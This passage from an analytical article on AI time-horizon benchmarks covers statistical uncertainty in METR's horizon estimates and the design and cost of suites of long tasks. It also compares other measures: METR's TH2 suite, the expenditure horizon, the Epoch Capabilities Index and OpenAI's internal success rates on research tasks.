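A jump in measured horizon between two releases has to be large to be good evidence of faster progress. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which came out two months earlier. At a doubling time of 131 days, two months of ordinary progress would multiply the horizon by about 1.4, so the unexplained increase is a factor of less than 1.5. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval is more than five times its estimated horizon. The apparent acceleration in those months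 could therefore have been a statistical artefact, as Lee says.

Rankings are reliable when models' horizons differ by well over a factor of two and the difference comes from many tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 is clearly ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But its lead over GPT-5 on TH1.1 (5.3 hours to 3.6 hours) is too small to show which model has the longer horizon without a paired analysis.

The multi-year trend is much more certain. The doubling time since 2023 is between about four and six months on both of METR's suites and on WeirdML, and no plausible error in human times would raise it to two years. The estimate is not reliable to two digits, since a revision of the suite changed it by 34 days.

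Acceleration is harder to establish because it is a difference between two growth rates. The interval for the doubling time since 2023 excludes the long-run figure of 196 days on TH1.1 but includes it on TH1. WeirdML's upper limit of 5.8 months (177 days) also suggests that growth has been faster since 2023 than over the whole period. The evidence is reasonably good, though long tasks with inflated human times could account for part of the apparent acceleration.

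Time horizons are much less useful for detecting acceleration within 2026. The best evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and doesn't convert ability into human time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic that used this index and included models the company had not released. The investigation found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz thinks that with public models alone, one could still argue that capabilities jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace didn't otherwise change.

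## Designing a task set for long horizons

A better suite than TH1.1 needs longer tasks, but people's time is expensive and agents improve quickly. The designer has to decide how long the tasks should be, how many to build at each length and how much to spend on timing people. The designer can settle these questions fairly definitely using the formulas for the horizon's standard error.

### Placing tasks for one agent

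If the slope is known, every task should be of a length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Estimating the slope as well requires tasks of different lengths, because a single pass rate can't determine both the slope and the horizon.

The classical solution is a D-optimal design, which makes the joint confidence region for the two parameters as small as possible. For a logistic curve it uses two task lengths, with half of the tasks at each. Put them where the log-odds of success are +x and −x, so that both have the same information weight, p(1 − p). With n tasks in total, the information weight S and the spread Q are

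S = n p(1 − p) and Q = n p(1 − p)(x/β)²

The confidence region is smallest when S × Q is largest, which happens when x maximises x p(1 − p). This requires x tanh(x/2) = 1, so x is 1.54. The shorter tasks should therefore be ones the agent passes 82% of the time, and the longer tasks ones it passes 18% of the time. At a slope of 0.6, these are 2.6 doublings either side of the horizon, so the shorter tasks are about a sixth as long as the horizon and the longer tasks about six times as long.

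| 50% time horizon | Shorter tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.3 hours | 48 hours |
| 12 hours | 2.0 hours | 71 hours |
| 30 hours | 5.0 hours | 178 hours |

For the 12-hour agent, the longer tasks are already more than twice as long as anything in TH1.1.

Each task in this design provides 58% as much information about the horizon as a task at the 50% point would. An interval of plus or minus one doubling therefore requires 74 independent tasks instead of 43, but those 74 tasks also measure the slope to within about 39%.

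A D-optimal design depends on the horizon and slope it is meant to estimate, so the designer has to guess both first. The guess can be fairly rough. If the horizon is two doublings higher than expected, the error in the estimated horizon hardly changes, because the longer tasks are then close to the 50% point. If it is four doublings higher, the error is nearly twice as large.

A more serious weakness is that two task lengths can't show whether a logistic curve has the wrong shape, because such a curve can fit any two pass rates exactly. A task set with only two lengths would miss a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

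### Density and headroom for many agents

A public suite also has to measure many agents, including some that don't exist yet. Different agents are best measured with tasks of different lengths, so the reasonable compromise is to include the same number of tasks in each doubling of human completion time.

For an agent well inside the range, the standard error is 1/√(βλ), where λ is the number of independent tasks per doubling. An interval of plus or minus one doubling then needs 3.84/β tasks per doubling, or seven at a slope of 0.6. The number rises as headroom shrinks, because the slope becomes harder to estimate:

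| Headroom in doublings | Tasks per doubling for ± 1 doubling | Tasks per doubling for ± ½ doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 7 | 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 34 |
| 2 | 11 | 43 |
| 1 | 17 | 66 |
| 0 | 31 | 124 |

TH1.1 has about 15 tasks per doubling over most of its range. If those tasks were independent, they would be enough for an interval of plus or minus one doubling until an agent had only slightly more than one doubling of headroom. TH1.1's main problem for strong agents was therefore that its longest tasks were too short, rather than that it had too few tasks per doubling.

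Two doublings of headroom is a sensible minimum. A third reduces the error by only about 12% and requires tasks twice as long. A suite for strong agents can also leave out most short tasks. Removing TH1.1's 138 tasks of up to half an hour would increase the error by only 6% for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. Half an hour is about 4½ doublings below that horizon, so the shortest tasks need to be only about that far below the horizon of the weakest agent of interest. A few easier tasks are still useful for detecting lapses.

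Growth uses up headroom quickly. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, each year of use takes 2.8 doublings. Suppose a suite opens when the best agent has a 16-hour horizon, and should still have two doublings of headroom when it retires:

| Period of use | Headroom needed at launch | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.4 doublings | about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work |
| 1 year | 4.8 doublings | about 440 hours, or 11 weeks |
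| 2 years | 7.6 doublings | about 3,100 hours, or a year and a half |

The time spent building tasks also matters, because agents' time horizons go through 1.4 doublings in six months of development, before the first measurement. Something similar happened in METR's project with Epoch AI, where agents had partly saturated the long tasks before the tasks were finished.

Horizons can also grow faster than the trend. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. Even growth in line with the median forecast would have left TH1.1 with room to measure only a third of a doubling more by December.

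Lee suggests adding tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, and so on, which he thinks would extend the benchmark's life by at least a couple of years. Going from 30 to 160 hours adds 2.4 doublings, which would take about 16 months at the six- or seven-month doubling time Lee uses, or ten months at a doubling time of 131 days. Extending the benchmark's life by a couple of years would therefore require tasks well beyond 160 hours.

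### What long baselines cost

Suppose METR builds 30 tasks between 30 and 60 hours and wants two successful baselines for each, at its minimum rate of $50 an hour. The midpoint of the range on a log scale is 42.4 hours. Sixty attempts of that length take 2,546 hours and cost about $127,000. Each further doubling of length doubles the price:

| Human time | Baselines for 30 tasks | Running total |
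|---|---|---|
| 30 to 60 hours | $127,000 | $127,000 |
| 60 to 120 hours | $255,000 | $382,000 |
| 120 to 240 hours | $509,000 | $891,000 |
| 240 to 480 hours | $1,018,000 | $1,909,000 |

Together, the four rows would cover roughly the range needed for one year of use. Using 11 tasks per doubling instead of 30 would reduce the total cost to $700,000.

These are minimum figures. Only about half of METR's attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for TH1 succeeded. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the total for the first row is $255,000, or $509,000 at $100 an hour. None of these figures includes the cost of writing and checking the tasks.

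Recruitment may be a tighter constraint than money. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers for tasks that last several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs. The people willing to do so might also differ from those who completed the shorter tasks, which would introduce a bias that grows with task length.

### New tasks, more runs or better baselines

The next table compares other ways to spend the $127,000. It assumes an agent with a 30-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, and an idealised version of TH1.1 with 16.3 independent tasks per doubling and no tasks longer than 30 hours.

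| Purchase | Fall in error if the slope is estimated | Fall in error if the slope is known |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks of 30 to 60 hours, each from a new family | 38% | 19% |
| The same number of tasks in ten new families of three | 26% | 11% |
| 636 tasks of two hours | 0% | 54% |
| Unlimited runs at the existing tasks | 4% | 4% |

The tasks in the third row cost the same in baseline wages as those in the first, although writing 636 tasks would cost far more than writing 30. If each agent has its own slope, those 636 tasks do not improve the horizon estimate. The additional results give a very precise height for the fitted curve at two hours, but for this agent the curve's error at two hours is almost uncorrelated with its error at 30 hours.

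If the slope is known, two-hour tasks are by far the best use of the budget, which is the strongest argument for combining cheap medium-length tasks with a shared slope. That argument assumes that the logistic curve holds across the four doublings from two hours to 30 hours, with the same slope for this agent as for the others. Long tasks are worth their cost mainly because they test this assumption.

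The second row assumes that pass rates within a family have a correlation of 0.5, so three tasks count as 1.5. Writing two variants of a finished task is much less work than inventing two new tasks, so it can be a reasonable choice. But if human time is the main constraint, each variant takes as long to baseline as an unrelated task and contributes half as much information. More runs add little here because runs on the same task mostly agree.

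Better baselines reduce error in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that this uncertainty widens METR's intervals by 14%, so perfect times would remove at most 12% of the wider interval. For a strong agent, adding tasks narrows the interval at least as much. But detecting a shared bias, such as estimates that are on average twice the true time, requires baselines.

These baselines are more useful spread across many tasks than repeated on a few. TH1.1 has 26 tasks of eight hours or more whose times are estimated. If the tasks are distributed within their ranges as assumed so far, one successful attempt at each would take about 350 hours and cost $17,000. If the estimates have errors as large as Barry measured for METR, these attempts would determine their average bias to within a factor of about 1.6. Three successful attempts at each of ten tasks would cost slightly more and determine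 it only to within a factor of two. Failed attempts would add to the cost of either approach.

This suggests spending a limited budget first on one baseline for every long task that has only an estimate, then on long tasks from new families, and last on additional runs.

### Choosing tasks adaptively

Computerised exams often estimate the candidate's ability after every answer and pick the next question near that level, because those questions give the most information about the candidate. A time-horizon benchmark could work the same way, starting an agent on one-hour tasks and moving to longer ones as it succeeds.

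Adaptive selection reduces the number of runs needed. In the calculation for TH1.1, testing an agent with a 12-hour time horizon only on tasks longer than half an hour would remove 61% of the runs and raise the error by 6%. But short tasks are usually the cheapest to run, so the cost would fall by much less than 61%.

Long tasks with reliable human times are scarce, and adaptive selection can't create more of them. An agent with a 30-hour horizon would quickly reach the hardest tasks in TH1.1, and there would be no harder ones to select.

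Adaptive testing also makes agents harder to compare. Much of the precision of a comparison comes from giving both agents the same tasks, and adaptive testing would give them different ones. It would also skip easy tasks on which an agent might fail unexpectedly. Giving every agent a fixed core of tasks, with optional easier and harder ones, would avoid most of these problems.

Designers can use the latest measured horizons to decide which tasks to build next. They should choose new tasks by how long they take humans and what kind of work they involve, not by whether current agents fail them. If designers keep only the tasks that today's best agent fails, the suite will underestimate that agent's horizon, and the next agents will appear to make a sudden jump simply because nobody selected the tasks against them.

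### METR's suite of November 2026

In its update of 20 November 2026, METR extended the measure with a new suite, TH2. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models and were mainly interested in abilities relevant to AI research and development. They wrote in their title that capabilities "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". One appendix covers difficulty estimation and baselining, and another covers diagnostics for the time horizon.

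Newsroom America, which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. The much longer tasks provide the headroom that TH1.1 lacked, but their human times are estimates. The longest estimates will again tend to be too high, because a new task set also has an upper end, so extending the range only moves this problem to longer durations.

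METR also included work that depends on judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored these and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Long tasks are slow and expensive to write, and the AI models METR tested could not yet write them to the standard its staff wanted. The strength of a zero score as evidence depends on the number of attempts, and no successes in 20 independent attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of 14%. Models may still be useful for parts of the work, since drafting one task from a good specification is easier than designing a whole evaluation.

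According to *MIT Technology Review*, the central question is how far progress on automatically checkable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to define. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder for a task such as choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

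Results on judgement tasks are better reported separately than fitted to the same success curve as the other tasks. People have to score these tasks, and their standards can differ. Human time may also relate differently to difficulty. An April 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When human time predicts success poorly, the curve has a low slope, which makes a 50% horizon imprecise and hard to interpret.

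### Graded scores

Pass-or-fail scoring discards information. An agent that completes 95% of a 60-hour project and one that never gets started both fail.

Statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose an agent's scores on tasks of a given length follow a normal distribution with a known spread, and the aim is to estimate the average. If the agent passes half of the time, a pass-or-fail result carries 64% of the information in the exact score, so one graded attempt is worth about 1.6 pass-or-fail attempts. The advantage grows as success becomes rarer:

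| Pass rate | Pass-or-fail attempts that match one graded attempt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 2.9 |
| 2% | 8.4 |

Graded scores are most useful on tasks that are too hard for current agents, because two agents that both fail every 100-hour task could still get clearly different scores. These tasks are also the most expensive to build.

Partial scores are hard to convert to human time. METR would need to know what people achieve after 10, 20 and 50 hours on the same task, instead of only when they finish. RE-Bench comes close because it scores people's work after a fixed eight hours, but METR converts those scores to pass or fail. Partial scores may also reward the easy parts of a project. An agent could reach 80% of the milestones in a 60-hour task but be unable to complete the last fifth, which may contain most of the difficulty.

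### The expenditure horizon

METR's *expenditure horizon* uses a graded score and is measured in money instead of time. According to The Decoder, it compares what an AI agent and a person have to spend to achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to be cheaper for small improvements and to fall behind as the budget grows. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two cost the same, including the cost of running the model and the experiments.

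METR estimated how much work went into the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, participants have reduced the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

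Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the time by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be used, though many were not very original.

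A contest to speed up training is especially useful for measuring long horizons because people have already done the work. A 33-fold speedup equals about 350 successive improvements of 1%. If each took 16 hours, the contest represents about 5,600 hours of work, far more than an evaluator could pay for. The task also has no fixed upper limit, since an agent can always try to make the training faster.

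The speedrun is only one task. Many runs across six models give a reasonable comparison on that problem but almost no information about other research problems. Sample size for time horizons is counted in task families, and here there is one. The human side of the comparison is also weak. METR stresses that the $2,500 figure is very uncertain, and most of the contributors' time went into failed ideas, which people may not remember accurately. An error in this figure changes every model's horizon.

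Several public contests with similar records would make the measure much more informative. Until then, it is better suited to tracking progress on one well-understood problem than to replacing a task suite.

### Indices that pool benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Because it needs no human completion times, it can draw on far more questions than any suite of long tasks. When one benchmark saturates, others can replace it without restarting the series. The drawback, according to Nguyen and Fithian, is that the index is less interpretable, since a ten-point difference does not translate into hours or dollars.

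Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for converting the index back to hours, in which about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch estimates frontier progress at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

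If five points correspond to one doubling, a gain of 14 points a year implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's 131 days, and a gain of 16.4 points a year implies 3.7 months. This agreement is partly expected, because the five-point rule comes from models that METR had already measured, but it still suggests that progress continued at a similar pace after METR's older suite ran out of long tasks.

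Using the rule to assign a horizon to a new model is riskier. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based it on Anthropic's own capability index. Because long tasks are missing, such an estimate assumes that a relationship found on shorter tasks also holds for longer ones. The same assumption makes METR's upper limits uncertain.

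An index also has the biases of the benchmarks it combines. Epoch AI found that progress in AI capabilities had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, and companies have deliberately trained models on them. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind makes an index more precise without making it more representative of other work.

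### Success rates on real research work

AI companies have another source of long tasks in the work their own staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the estimated success rate of its agents on internal research tasks by human time:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The two rows are one doubling apart, so they determine a logistic curve for each month. The curve's 50% point rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of five months. With the slope fixed at 0.6, the 50% point rises from 40 minutes to 2.6 hours, and the doubling time is 3.6 months. Both versions extrapolate below two hours in March, so the difference between their results is a fair indication of how uncertain estimates from two buckets are.

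The 80% points from the first version rise much less, from about 13 minutes to 16, because the slope falls from 0.69 to 0.46. An agent that improves mainly on long tasks gains little at 80% success, even if it gains a lot at 50%. This helps explain why Naam, who uses 80% success throughout, can argue from the same data that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown far more slowly than the forecasts predict.

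Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and at nine minutes for Google. The horizons predicted from the Epoch index and METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of human time, since METR uses newcomers and the companies' estimates presumably describe people who know the project. Naam says this difference could be as much as tenfold, which would leave a factor of three or four. Real work also has messier instructions and stricter standards, which could plausibly account for much of the rest.

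Internal data have large advantages because the tasks are real and arrive continuously. Staff will keep assigning harder work as agents improve, so the supply of long tasks shouldn't run out. OpenAI can also compare kinds of work. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% involving launching one and 25% involving writing code to run and serve models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories from August to October, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

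These differences are also the main problem, because the mix of tasks isn't fixed. According to iXBT, OpenAI cautions that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If the success rates for monitoring and serving code also apply to tasks of two to four hours, switching a tenth of those tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the success rate by 5.4 points without any improvement in the agents. Explaining the whole increase from 23% to 46% would require 43% of the tasks to switch, so the change in mix is unlikely to be the only cause. A change in mix could also lower the success rate, if researchers now give agents the harder work that they used to keep for themselves.

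Outsiders can't rerun a company's internal tasks or test a competitor's model on them, and both the success rates and the human times are estimates. Internal data are therefore poor evidence for ranking models, though they are good evidence of how useful agents are within one company. They would be more comparable over time if companies published success rates for each combination of work type and task length, so that readers could hold the mix of tasks constant.

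### A design checklist

1. Run a small pilot before paying for baselines. If the slope is near 0.3 instead of 0.6, a given precision at the 50% point takes four times as many tasks, and another measure may be better.
2. Set the shortest tasks about 4½ doublings below the weakest agent of interest, and keep a few easier ones to detect lapses.
3. Plan for at least 11 independent tasks per doubling if an interval of plus or minus one doubling is enough, and 43 for half a doubling.
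4. Set the longest tasks two doublings above the horizon expected on the day the suite retires, allowing for the months spent building it.
5. Draw long tasks from as many families as possible, and decide what counts as a family before any agent attempts them.
6. Get one timed attempt at every long task before paying for a second attempt at any of them.
7. Record partial scores even if the headline result is pass or fail.
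8. Once an agent has less than one doubling of headroom, report a lower limit for its horizon and start on the next set of tasks.
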